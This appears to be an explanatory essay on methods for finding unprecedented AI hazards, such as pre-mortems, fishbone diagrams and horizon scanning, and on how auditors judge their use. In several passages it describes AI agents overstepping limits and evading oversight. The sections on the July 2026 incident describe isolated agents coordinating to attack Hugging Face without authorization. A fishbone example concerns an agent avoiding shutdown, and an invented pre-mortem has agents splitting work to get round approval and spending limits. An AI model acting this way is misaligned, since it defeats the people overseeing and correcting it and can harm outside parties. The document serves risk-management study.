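# Techniques for identifying unprecedented AI hazards, and how auditors judge whether they were used

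## Unprecedented hazards, risk registers and audits

A risk register is a list of the risks an organisation has identified, with an owner, an assessment and a planned response for each. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long assessed risk, and companies that develop advanced AI now keep registers too. Much of what goes into a register comes from experience. After something fails, someone records how and how often it failed, and adds it to the next version of the register. AI developers have a short record to draw on, and some of the harms that worry them most have never happened. An unprecedented hazard is one with no recorded occurrence from which anyone could learn its form or frequency.

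Looking for unprecedented hazards takes imagination, which companies can structure with identification techniques. In a pre-mortem, a team supposes that a project has already failed and explains why. Other techniques include scanning for early signs of change, working through invented futures in a workshop, questioning experts under fixed rules, and using the findings of people whose job is to attack the system (red-teaming). Whether these techniques find hazards is a separate question from how an outside auditor, who arrives months later and relies on documents and interviews, can tell whether a technique changed the risk register.

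### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) collect the definitions and examine how well they fit the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A risk source is an element that, alone or in combination with others, has the potential to give rise to risk. A hazard is a source of potential harm. Ziosi and colleagues treat it as a special class of risk source, with an inherent property or state that does harm once something activates it. High voltage and pathogens are hazards in this sense. Ambiguous decision authority is only a risk source, because it has no such property or state.

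Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, take "hazard" in standards to mean essentially what others call a "risk source". This broader meaning is safer when searching for hazards, because a team that stops to argue over whether a bad incentive is inherently harmful may lose the idea.

ISO defines an event as an occurrence or a change in a particular set of circumstances, consequences as the outcomes of an event that affect objectives, and a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk. ISO has two definitions of risk. The general standard, ISO 31000, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which covers gains as well as losses. The safety guide, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give the safety guide priority for frontier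 AI. This matters because a company could fill its risk register with threats to its own revenue and still count as managing risk under the general definition.

The safety definition of risk is hard to apply to unprecedented hazards because half of it, the probability of harm, is missing. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can estimate such a probability from the failure rates of parts. Nobody has comparable counts for a harm that has not occurred, and Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, add that catastrophic harms from AI would probably not happen twice, so the counts may never exist.

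An entry is one risk as recorded in the register. Ziosi and colleagues say that a traceable, auditable register also needs to record the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods used to identify risks, and a version history. A bare list is of little use to an auditor because the line "loss of control over agents" looks the same whether a team debated it for two days or copied it from a competitor's website. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs the entry's provenance, meaning its documented origin.

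### Three things people call unknown risks

The phrase "unknown risks" covers three situations that call for different work. The most common is a local gap, where other people know the hazard well but the company's risk register lacks it. The second is an unprecedented hazard, which has no recorded occurrence anywhere, though someone may have described it in a paper or in conversation. The third is a hazard that nobody has thought of.

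Staff can close most local gaps by comparing the register with published catalogues, incident reports and other developers' disclosures, and adding what is missing. This needs no special technique, although a good session using one will often turn up local gaps too.

The identification techniques are meant for finding unprecedented hazards, and none of them requires a past case. They require people who understand how the parts of a system behave, and a procedure that makes those people combine the parts in ways they had not tried.

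No one can aim a technique at an unconceived hazard. A session may identify a hazard that nobody had thought of before, but that hazard is then unprecedented rather than unconceived. Nobody can count the unconceived hazards that remain, so no company could show an auditor that there are none.

Hazards also move between these situations, sometimes quickly. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages, and 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. The next month METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, described the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The figures come from *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) by Cotra,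 one of the investigators.

*OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (CyberScoop, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which described the incident as the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". OpenAI has an interest in the event looking unforeseeable, so the label deserves some caution. Cotra's account still lends it support, because she is an experienced investigator and did not guess what form the incident had taken, even though she knew before she began that several models had taken part. She assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, that one had spawned several helpers, or that the evaluation had been a multi-agent one from the start, and all three guesses were wrong.

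That does not mean nobody had conceived of the hazard. In April Ziosi and colleagues had written that most assessments examined models in isolation and that tests of many interacting agents remained underdeveloped. They were criticising testing rather than forecasting an attack, but their criticism shows that researchers had groups of agents in mind. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know about the board or what the messages meant. By then the gap in knowledge was partly local, because some people at the company had seen part of the hazard and others had not.

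OpenAI's statement does not mention a risk register, so it does not show whether the company had listed this hazard. For every other developer, the hazard now has a precedent, and a register that still omits it has a local gap.

### Why incident records and published lists are not enough

Records of past harm are a natural place to start looking for hazards, and AI has at least two public ones: the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Ziosi and colleagues think they are useful for reference but give two reasons not to rely on them. Many such databases are built from voluntary reports, so they may over-represent incidents that drew attention and under-represent those that were more likely or more severe. Records of past incidents also cannot reflect incidents that have yet to occur.

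Compulsory reporting could in principle correct the reporting bias, but it would not fix the other defect. A larger database would give better frequencies for the harms it records, but it would still have no entry for a harm that has not happened. Ziosi and colleagues therefore list the systematic identification of events without historical precedent as an open problem. They classify it as a challenge to traditional risk management rather than a failure by companies to apply agreed methods.

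Published taxonomies, which sort risks into categories, go somewhat further. Koessler and Schuett, who reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, distinguish taxonomies in the strict sense, which are based on empirical data, from typologies, which are based on concepts. They recommend typologies for the ultimate harms, because no data exist on catastrophic harm from AI, and taxonomies for the risk sources, because data exist on some of them. A typology can help identify hazards that have never occurred, because if its categories are meant to cover everything, an empty one can prompt someone to ask what would belong in it.

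But the categories are only as good as their makers' understanding of the subject. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning from Koessler and Schuett that taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness. Gipiškis and colleagues designed their catalogue to work as a checklist and expect checklists to make an oversight much less likely, but they tell readers not to treat the catalogue or anything derived from it as exhaustive. When a whole industry works from the same few lists, all the registers end up missing the same hazards.

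### Reasoning forward and reasoning backward

People have to reason about causes to find hazards that aren't on the lists. They can reason forward from a source to what could follow from it, or backward from a harm to what could have caused it.

Working forward from a deviation to its consequences can be quite mechanical, as in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team takes one parameter of a system and applies a fixed set of guidewords to it, such as "no", "more" and "less". Each combination is a possible deviation from the design, and the team asks what would follow from it and what might cause it. For example, applying "more" to communication between AI agents leads the team to ask what would happen if the agents communicated more than intended. That question is clearly relevant after July 2026, but it is easy to pick the right parameter in hindsight. Ziosi and colleagues caution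 that engineers developed such methods for bounded, deterministic systems, and that general-purpose AI is not a system of that kind.

To work backward from an undesired event to its causes, Koessler and Schuett recommend the fishbone method. A team writes the event at the head of a diagram shaped like a fish skeleton and draws categories of cause as the bones. Within each category, it asks "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. In aviation, the event might be a tyre failure. Under "machinery", the team finds that the tyres were mismatched because one old tyre had been replaced with a newer version. Koessler and Schuett also apply the method to an AI agent that avoids being shut down during an evaluation. Their suggested categories include the model's dangerous capabilities, the researchers who run the evaluation and the evaluation process. Asking how the process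 might contribute leads to small, checkable causes, such as a shift change during which no one is watching.

A backward search cannot begin from a harm that nobody has named, and if the team leaves out a category, it misses every cause in it. The fishbone also shows causes as linear chains, so it handles feedback loops badly. Koessler and Schuett mention competition between developers as a case it does not suit. They add that asking "why?" about matters people have long thought about may only organize what the team already knows.

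A forward search depends on its starting points. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what models are able and inclined to do, and give less systematic attention to the access and tools that models have in a deployment. A team that reasons forward from capabilities alone will leave access and tools out of the scenarios it derives. Koessler and Schuett also note that there is little evidence that scenarios developed in this way come true. They advise companies to use several techniques in any given situation. This seems right, mainly because a hazard that is hard to see by reasoning forward may be easy to see by reasoning backward from a harm.

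### What a governance audit examines

A governance audit is an independent examination of how an organisation manages risk and makes decisions. The auditor examines how the company looked for hazards, who decided what to do about them, and on what grounds, whereas a model tester examines what the model does. The auditor compares evidence, such as minutes, interviews and old versions of the risk register, with an audit criterion, which is a requirement or commitment that the company has to meet under a law, a standard or its own policy.

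Internal auditors are employees who usually report to the board or one of its committees, not to the managers whose work they examine. They can see a great deal, but they share an employer with the people they judge. Outside auditors' contracts largely determine what they can see. A regulator may have legal power to demand documents, but usually knows less about the company's day-to-day work.

The July incident shows how much the scope of an inquiry matters. Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, explains in a summary published under the same title as METR's report that the agreement with OpenAI confined them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators took no payment and had unusually good access, working from about 1,300 transcripts. But their investigation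 was not a governance audit, and it does not support a verdict, favourable or otherwise, on how OpenAI searches for hazards.

An auditor can judge hazard identification by how the search was done or by what it found. Judging by the result, for example by checking whether an accident was listed in the risk register, is tempting but unreliable. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that formal safety engineering always assumes human fallibility, so none of its steps can give absolute certainty. A good search can therefore miss a hazard, while a poor one can list it by luck, especially if the entries are vague. Among three hundred vague entries, at least one will resemble almost any accident, and an entry such as "misuse of autonomous systems" will seem afterwards to have predicted it.

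A single result gives an auditor little basis for a finding on whether a search for hazards was careful. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful search finds a given unprecedented hazard half the time and a careless search finds it one time in five. An auditor who starts at even odds that the search was careful should raise that probability to about 71 per cent if the search found the hazard and lower it to about 38 per cent if the search missed it. Usually the auditor has even less evidence, because the hazards have not occurred, and their absence so far does not show that the entries in the risk register were wrong.

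Missing a hazard is stronger evidence that a team was careless if the hazard was a local gap, meaning that others knew of it but the team did not. For example, if careful teams find a widely published hazard 95% of the time and careless teams find it 50% of the time, an auditor who first thought a team equally likely to be careful or careless would, after a miss, put the chance that it was careful at about one in eleven. When nobody had thought of the hazard, a miss tells the auditor almost nothing about the search, since careful and careless teams would both have missed it.

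Before drawing conclusions from a missed hazard, an auditor has to establish what people knew, or could have found out, at the time. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The dates of those signals are the most useful detail for an auditor, because an observation that a team made in late May is evidence of what information was available then, and hindsight can't distort it much.

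Judging the search also has a weakness, because a company can stage a search. Koessler and Schuett urge developers to set up structures through which the results of risk assessments can affect decisions. Without them, a well-documented workshop may be ritual use, meaning that the company carried out the technique in a way that could not have changed the register or a decision. Both ritual and genuine use can produce minutes and an attendance list. To tell them apart, an auditor has to know what a technique should produce when people use it seriously, and that depends on how the technique works.

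## Pre-mortems

A pre-mortem needs a plan, a meeting room and some paper, and it takes about half a day. Gary Klein, who studies how people make decisions, set out the method in a two-page magazine article, *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). He argues that many projects fail because people who know a plan's weaknesses keep quiet about them while the team could still change the plan. Most of his steps remove a reason for keeping quiet.

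### The procedure

The leader begins by briefing the team on the plan, so that everyone criticises the same thing. EFCOG's 2017 report *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, written by contractors who run sites for the US Department of Energy, recommends holding the session early, when people feel less guilty about finding fault, but not before the team knows enough about the project. It also recommends that the briefing cover the first period of operation. A team that hears only about construction has little reason to imagine a failure that starts after opening day. At an AI developer, many of the worst failures would start after deployment, so the briefing has to cover what the system will have access to and who will monitor it.

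Next the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. The team then has to explain why the plan failed instead of arguing about whether it could. McDermott (2023), on a blog of the research organisation MITRE, recalls how Klein showed a class why this is necessary. Klein gave the class time to read the workshop agenda and asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events and had explained them away. Two decades earlier, as a new graduate in a meeting where Klein did declare a failure, McDermott had felt pressure to say something insightful to belong in the room. People want to look competent in both situations, but once the leader has declared a failure, they can do so by finding a flaw.

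Everyone then spends a few minutes alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the imagined failure, especially those they would normally leave out as impolitic. In one of Klein's examples, an executive at a very large company suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest faded when the chief executive retired. The Energy Department contractors forbid talking at this stage, which can last twenty minutes, because they say the most vocal people dominate ordinary brainstorming and the others follow them or wander off the subject. Their facilitators move on when fewer than a fifth of the team are writing at once.

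The leader goes round the table, starting with the project manager, and each person reads out one reason at a time until the lists run out. If the first speaker read out a whole list, the next might have nothing left to add. Klein does not explain why the manager goes first, but presumably staff find it easier to name a flaw once the person responsible for the plan has named one. The Uncertainty Project, a website about decision-making, adds that nobody should discuss or object to a reason until everyone has finished reading theirs out.

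The last step is to revise the plan. In Klein's version, the project manager reviews the list after the session and looks for ways to strengthen the plan. The contractors have the whole team write a response under each risk before anyone leaves. The difference matters to an auditor because in Klein's version one person, often the one with the most invested in the plan, can drop an item without anybody noticing.

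Klein gives two cases in which the method worked. In the first, a team was building software for military planners, and a man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. The developers already had a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In the second, a senior executive said that a research project had failed because the team had too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints during the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

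Klein, who invented the method, chose both cases, so they are weak evidence of how often it works. In both, the pre-mortem brought out an important fact that someone in the room already knew. Someone at OpenAI also knew the important fact before the attack on Hugging Face, and a pre-mortem might have helped if it had included both the team that had seen the message board and the leaders who had not. Finding a hazard that nobody in the room has encountered is harder, and Klein's cases are not evidence that a pre-mortem can do it.

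### The 30% claim

Klein's article cites one piece of research, a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. According to Klein, they found that imagining an event has already happened increases "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Jason Collins's *The premortem*, a chapter reviewing the evidence, compares this sentence with what they found. People who treated an outcome as certain produced about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as something that might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

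Someone who lists ten reasons for a failure and then thirteen under the new instruction has produced 30% more, even if the extra three are all wrong. By using the word "correctly", Klein treats a count of reasons as a measure of accuracy. Mitchell and her colleagues were more careful. FM magazine's *The premortem* quotes them as theorising that looking back from an imagined future "might improve decision making".

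The stronger claim has since spread. The Energy Department contractors attach Klein's article to their report and repeat that the technique increases the ability to identify risks by up to 30%. A company that cites this figure in its risk policy has probably copied it from a guide, and an auditor should not accept it as evidence that the company's sessions find real hazards.

### Confidence, blame and action

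Several later experiments measured people's confidence in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza epidemic. The five conditions included listing pros and cons, listing only cons, and a pre-mortem. According to Collins, the pre-mortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. Veinott and her colleagues attribute the effect to treating the failure as certain and focusing on reasons for it. Listing cons also directs attention to a plan's flaws, so the pre-mortem's larger effect suggests that treating the failure as certain contributes to it.

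When the students went on to propose solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. That may be reasonable if the solutions were good. But a team can also feel reassured after a pre-mortem just because it has written something next to every problem, and a confidence rating doesn't show whether the solutions were good.

*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, describes a smaller version with 53 students, who evaluated a university's plan to make people change their email passwords within five days of a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than students who imagined that it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, pre-mortems done alone and in groups did not differ significantly in their effects on confidence, but with so few people there could still be a real difference in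 either direction.

Lower confidence helps an overconfident team, but it does not by itself add hazards to a risk register. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022) examined what people did after a pre-mortem. Across three studies and a pilot, 2,345 people predicted basketball play-offs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined a bad outcome and explained it (the pre-mortem), while others imagined a good outcome, imagined an outcome not specified as good or bad, or did no exercise. The pre-mortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success, but made no difference to whether people took action to improve their results, such as doing research or updating a prediction.

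Gandhi and colleagues also found that people doing a pre-mortem blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill and effort. These were individuals thinking about their own performance, and a team examining a shared plan may behave differently. Auditors can still check for this pattern. If an AI developer's imagined failures all begin with a hostile government, a reckless competitor or a brilliant hacker, and none with the developer's own decisions, the developer may have left out the causes it could do most about.

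### Does it find more risks than other methods?

Veinott supervised three experiments at Michigan Technological University that compared the pre-mortem with other ways of checking a plan. In the first, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, using a pre-mortem for half of the exercises and a standard military method for the other half. The teams committed fewer fouls with the pre-mortem, were less prone to fixate while solving problems, and took no longer. *Premortem light*, a talk about the experiment, adds that their plans were better. This is the most encouraging result about performance, but the cadets found out within minutes whether a plan worked, whereas a company looking for unprecedented hazards may wait years or never find out.

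The second experiment compared the pre-mortem with a worst-case scenario method. Seventy-two people used one or the other to evaluate their group's plan for an engineering task, and the numbers of reasons and solutions did not differ significantly. In the third experiment, 82 people evaluated a complex, unfamiliar plan, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons. Its advantage over the worst-case method therefore seems to depend on the task. The two methods also produced different kinds of reasons in both experiments, which supports using both and is consistent with Koessler and Schuett's advice to combine techniques.

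EFCOG reviewed 39 pre-mortems from projects at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. The sessions identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each, with a range of 11 to 60. Of 425 risks that reached the projects' registers, 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems. The other 26% came from later reviews that used guide lists to go through the work activity by activity. The two sources had about the same mix of high, moderate and low risks.

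The 74% figure favors the pre-mortem because it came first, and the first method used collects the risks that any method would have found. No comparable projects started with the activity reviews, and people who already used and recommended pre-mortems wrote the report. The more useful figure may be the 26% of risks on the registers that came from other sources, since these were not minor risks and the site had almost eight years of practice.

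None of this evidence concerns surprises in particular. The main study that does is Gallop, Willy and Bischoff's *How to catch a black swan* (2016), which defines a "black swan" as an unprecedented, hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic risk. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team received the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse, and had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

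The plan came from a historical case, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which technique a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. A risk counted as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 on both. The panel also checked which teams had named the surprises from the real case.

Collins reports that the pre-mortem teams identified significantly more quality risks, proposed more effective changes to the plan, and did better at finding the historical surprises. But the abstract of Gallop's dissertation, also titled *How to Catch a Black Swan*, says the pre-mortem was superior "in three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests there were others in which it was not. The sample is also small. Members of a team influence one another, so each team counts as one observation, and 101 people in teams of four to six make between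 17 and 25 teams, or roughly ten for each technique.

### What a case with a known answer can show

Participants in the torpedo experiment faced a problem similar to that of people looking for an unprecedented hazard. Unless they recognised the case, they had to find the surprises by thinking about how the parts would behave together. The experiment is good evidence that experienced people can sometimes do this in 45 minutes, and some evidence that a pre-mortem helps them.

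The scoring was unrealistic because the panel already knew what the real surprises were. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a classic paper, found that people who learn how events turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely and change their minds about which facts were relevant. Panel members may therefore have recognised the real surprise in a loosely worded idea that would have meant nothing to the project's managers at the time. This could have inflated the number of surprises found. But the panel did not know which technique each team had used, so the leniency should have helped both techniques about equally and is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

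The answer sheet also contains only what happened. If a team described an equally serious failure that the real project avoided by luck, the description could still score well for quality, but it would not count as finding a surprise. When a company looks for AI hazards that have never occurred, every idea on its list can likewise be scored for quality but not counted as a surprise found. The company therefore cannot work out what share of the coming surprises its session has caught, and the torpedo results do not provide that number.

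The torpedo result also comes from a better-understood subject. Engineers know a good deal about fuses, and experienced ones should be able to find surprises that arise when familiar parts are combined in a new way. Far less is known about how thousands of AI agents behave together. A developer could build a similar test around the attack on Hugging Face, giving participants only what the company knew in June 2026, but anyone qualified to take part has almost certainly read about what happened in July. For now, the torpedo result is a reason to expect a pre-mortem to widen a search for hazards, but it does not show how many of the possible hazards the search has covered.

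### An invented session

The following session is invented, and so are all its figures. An AI developer plans to deploy several thousand cooperating agents that will do research with little supervision. Before the launch, twelve people hold a pre-mortem. The leader describes the plan, including the agents' tools, budgets and shared storage, and then announces that it is a year later and the deployment has ended in disaster. The twelve write in silence for fifteen minutes. Three of their stories, slightly tidied, are these:

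- **The shared mistake.** One agent stored a wrong result in the agents' common notebook. Others built on it, and when agents checked one another's work they checked it against the same notebook. Staff took the agreement of four hundred agents for four hundred confirmations and relied on the result when they designed a safety measure.
- **The divided experiment.** Agents needed human approval for any large experiment. They learned that small ones went through faster and began to split their work. No agent broke a rule, but together they ran a dangerous experiment that no person had seen whole or would have approved.
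- **The lost weekend.** On a Friday night an engineer saw something odd and wanted to stop all the agents. Stopping them would have destroyed six weeks of work, and the plan did not say who could accept that loss. The engineer waited until Monday.

The third story describes a risk source rather than a hazard in the strict sense, but the leader keeps it. It is the only one of the three whose main cause is a gap in the company's own plan, and Gandhi's results suggest that people tend to leave such causes out.

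The twelve sheets contain 60 ideas. Many are versions of the same idea, so the leader and two participants sort them, as practitioners often do with larger groups. They merge two ideas only if the harm comes about in the same way and the same response would deal with both. Another participant has written that agents would split one big purchase of computing power into many small ones to avoid a spending limit. The sorters merge this with the divided experiment, because a check on the agents' combined activity would catch either. A third participant has written that the agents would overspend because nobody was adding up the bills. The sorters keep this idea separate, because the agents are not getting round a limit and ordinary bookkeeping would solve the problem.

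Of the 60 ideas, 26 are unlike any other. The remaining 34 fall into 12 groups: six of two ideas, three of three, two of four and one of five. Each group is merged into one idea, so the session ends with 26 + 12 = 38 distinct ideas, a little above the average at Savannah River. All 38 then go to the people who decide what enters the risk register.

Merging ideas is necessary, but it can easily lose a hazard. If the sorters had used a broad heading such as "agents evade controls", they could have reduced the 60 ideas to ten, but the list would no longer have mentioned the divided experiment, and the heading would have been too vague to act on. An auditor who sees only the short list cannot tell that a hazard has been lost.

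The overlap between the sheets can also be used to estimate how much the session missed. A rough statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of things seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Here, 26 of the 60 entries were ideas that appeared only once, so if a thirteenth person much like the other twelve had added one more idea, the chance that it was new would have been about 43%. The session had plainly not exhausted what such people could think of, and a second one would probably have been worth the time.

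The estimate treats ideas as random draws from a common pool, which they are not, and it cannot account for hazards that nobody like these twelve would think of. It can also be misleadingly low, as it would have been if all twelve had read the same published list of AI risks beforehand and repeated one another.

### What a session leaves behind

The most valuable records of a pre-mortem are the individual lists that people wrote before anyone spoke. The invented session produced twelve, in different handwriting and vocabulary. Their repetition shows that five people independently feared the same thing, which the merged list does not show. The lists also preserve ideas that their writers decided not to read out. Klein's procedure makes such omissions quite likely, because each person has to give a new reason and so skips any already given. The rest of the session record consists of the sheets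 on the wall, with responses under each risk, and the versions of the plan from before and after the session.

Some people who run honest pre-mortems keep no written record of them. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, describe using the technique on American defence strategies. Miller led a couple of dozen concept reviews, and his team learned something new from the technique every time. But they worked "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record" because they feared that internal opponents would use the results to attack a strategy, or that the results would leak to the press or Congress. A company's lawyers could make much the same argument about regulators and lawsuits. Such a pre-mortem may be candid, but an auditor who arrives a year later will have only people's memories to go on.

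A pre-mortem can easily become a formality. A writer at The Muse, a careers website, claims without giving data that most teams skip the individual writing step. That step keeps the leader's opinion from influencing everyone else's. Without it, the leader can read out a prepared list of reasons the project has failed and ask whether anybody disagrees. The others are then in the position of Klein's class, invited to comment on a finished document, and are likely to respond in the same way. The minutes will still record a pre-mortem with, say, twelve people present and 38 risks identified, but there will be only one list, in one person's wording, and its file may have been created before the meeting.

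## Horizon scanning and scenario workshops

Horizon scanning looks outside the company for developments that a pre-mortem could miss, because a pre-mortem uses only what its participants know about their own plan. They may not have heard of a method that a university laboratory released last week, or of a competitor's decision to let its agents spend money. In a scenario workshop, participants take changes that people have already noticed and work out what could follow if several happened together. A company can use either technique alone, but a scan is a good source of changes for a workshop.

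*A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* (Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues, 2014) defines horizon scanning as a systematic search for potentially significant threats and opportunities "that are not well recognized within a particular field". An issue can count under this definition even if specialists in other fields know it well, so a scan will find issues that are new only to the field being scanned as well as unprecedented hazards. Practitioners call the early signs of an important development "weak signals", a term that *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025) also uses.

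The best-documented model for horizon scanning comes from nature conservation. William Sutherland of Cambridge University has led an annual scan since 2009, and he and his colleagues publish their procedure and check what became of the issues they identified in earlier scans. In *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025), the news site Mongabay likens the latest scan to a risk register.

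### How a scan works

The scans began after conservationists failed to anticipate the environmental costs of biofuels. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall that conservationists had not discussed the possible costs, which became apparent only much later. They think their profession could have foreseen the issue if anyone had been looking.

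The first step is to decide who will look for hazards and where. In the 2026 scan that Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers each submitted two to five issues that might affect conservation in the next five to ten years. They also canvassed about 700 other people. The organisers counted an email or social media post to a large audience as one contact unless more than one person replied. An AI developer should count the same way, since posting a question in a channel with 3,000 members does not amount to consulting all of them.

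The canvassing seems to have been worthwhile. Sutherland and his colleagues thank six outsiders by name for suggesting five of the 15 issues on the final list. A panel that relied only on its own members might have missed some of those issues.

Participants also search published sources. In *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators identifies world-leading legislation*, a scan of threats and opportunities for wild pollinators, 18 experts searched recent scientific papers, news, blogs, podcasts, social media and reports by governments and charities. Much of this is "grey literature", which appears outside academic journals. It contains the weak signals that scanners want, but there is far too much for a small panel to read.

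*A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* compares automated and expert scanning. Automated searches can cover more material, and do so systematically, but someone has to choose the keywords and filter the results. Experts can pass on information that is not yet online and, more importantly for unprecedented hazards, can recognise an issue that has no established keywords. For example, before July 2026, a search for "sandbox escape" would have returned plenty about single AI models breaking out of their test environments, but probably little about isolated agents setting up a message board.

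Language models don't need keywords, but they have a related weakness, which is that they may return mainly hazards that people have already written about. *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology* describes an exercise in which five general-purpose models listed and ranked the risks of using AI in a branch of lung medicine. It recommends treating such lists as hypotheses about what people discuss, as reflected in the models' training data, and not as evidence of how often harm occurs. The organisers of the 2026 conservation scan found that participants had used generative AI to prepare two issues. They gave both extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final 15. Two cases don't prove this weakness, but a developer that replaces its panel with a model should expect it.

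Someone then has to describe each signal clearly enough for strangers to judge it. The 2014 scan used descriptions of about 200 words. Organisers also have to bring the issues to a similar level of detail before anyone scores them. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, which followed Sutherland's procedure with 27 participants, warns that a broad issue such as "regulation of bioengineering" contains many detailed ones and so typically scores higher than any one of them. Yet Sutherland and Ockendon find that the most successful issues are often specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, because people have usually heard of vague ones and find them hard to respond to. Scoring broad and narrow issues together will therefore favour the least useful ones.

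### Scoring, discussion and rescoring

Participants in the 2026 scan submitted 96 issues. The organisers removed six about funding shifts that were already happening and merged two pairs of near-duplicates, leaving 88. Each participant scored every issue alone and in confidence, from 1 to 1,000, according to its novelty and potential impact. Because people tire during a long scoring exercise, the organisers randomly gave each participant the issues in one of three orders, so that the same issues did not always come last.

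They then converted each person's scores into ranks, so a participant who gave everything high marks had no more influence than one who rarely went above 300. They also dropped issues that more than 55% of participants had heard of, although participants could argue for keeping any they thought important enough. After this and a few other adjustments, 35 issues went forward to a workshop.

Before the workshop, each participant examined four or five issues submitted by others. In the 2014 scan, the person who had suggested an issue could not be among the first three to discuss it. This kept that person from framing the discussion, much as silent writing does in a pre-mortem. Participants scored each issue again after discussing it, and the organisers then revealed the 15 with the best median ranks. The procedure is a version of the Delphi technique, in which experts give their judgements separately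 and can revise them.

The organisers switched from mean to median scores to reduce bias. A median stops a few enthusiasts from pushing a pet issue onto the list, but it can also hide a warning that only a few people are qualified to give. If ten of 26 participants rank an issue first and the other 16 rank it sixtieth, its median rank is 60, the same as it would be without the ten. Conservationists can accept this because they want a short list to publish. A developer searching for unprecedented hazards should look separately at any issue on which participants disagree sharply, because the minority may know something the others do not.

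Companies also need to change the novelty filter. An issue that most participants have heard of is no use to Sutherland's readers, but it may be missing from a company's risk register. The company should send such issues to whoever fills gaps in the register instead of discarding them.

A yearly scan is also probably too slow for AI. An annual meeting would probably not have fallen in the weeks between OpenAI staff noticing the agents' message board and the attack on Hugging Face. The message board was a signal from inside the company, so a developer that scans only external sources would have missed it. Cost is not a major obstacle. Sutherland and Ockendon put the total annual budget for their scan at £9,000 and say they often spend less, although this presumably leaves out most of the participants' time.

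### What became of the issues

After the tenth scan, the organisers reviewed the 15 issues from the first. *Ten Years On* reports that five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged. Twelve conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the issues and more involved in them. Sutherland and Ockendon's summary, that almost all the issues had grown in importance, is more positive than these figures.

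Eleven out of 15 is a respectable result for issues that were little known when the panel chose them. But the review has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether one well-read conservationist working alone would have done as well. The organisers also judged their own scan. And the review started from the panel's chosen issues, so it could not count important ones the panel had missed.

The 2014 scan proposes checking whether the proportion of emerging issues that nobody identified goes down. That would require a separate list of issues that did emerge, preferably drawn up by people who had not seen the scans. Testing whether the scoring helped would require organisers to keep the rejected submissions. If the rejected issues later became important as often as the chosen ones, the scoring would have added nothing to the original collection.

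The 2026 scan reviews six issues from 2016, including the rise of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Sutherland and colleagues say this issue has developed rapidly. Their evidence is that conservationists now use AI to identify species, process images and sound recordings, and draw maps. These uses are important, but they are not superintelligence. The label was broad enough for the reviewers to count a different development as a success, which can also happen with a vague register entry.

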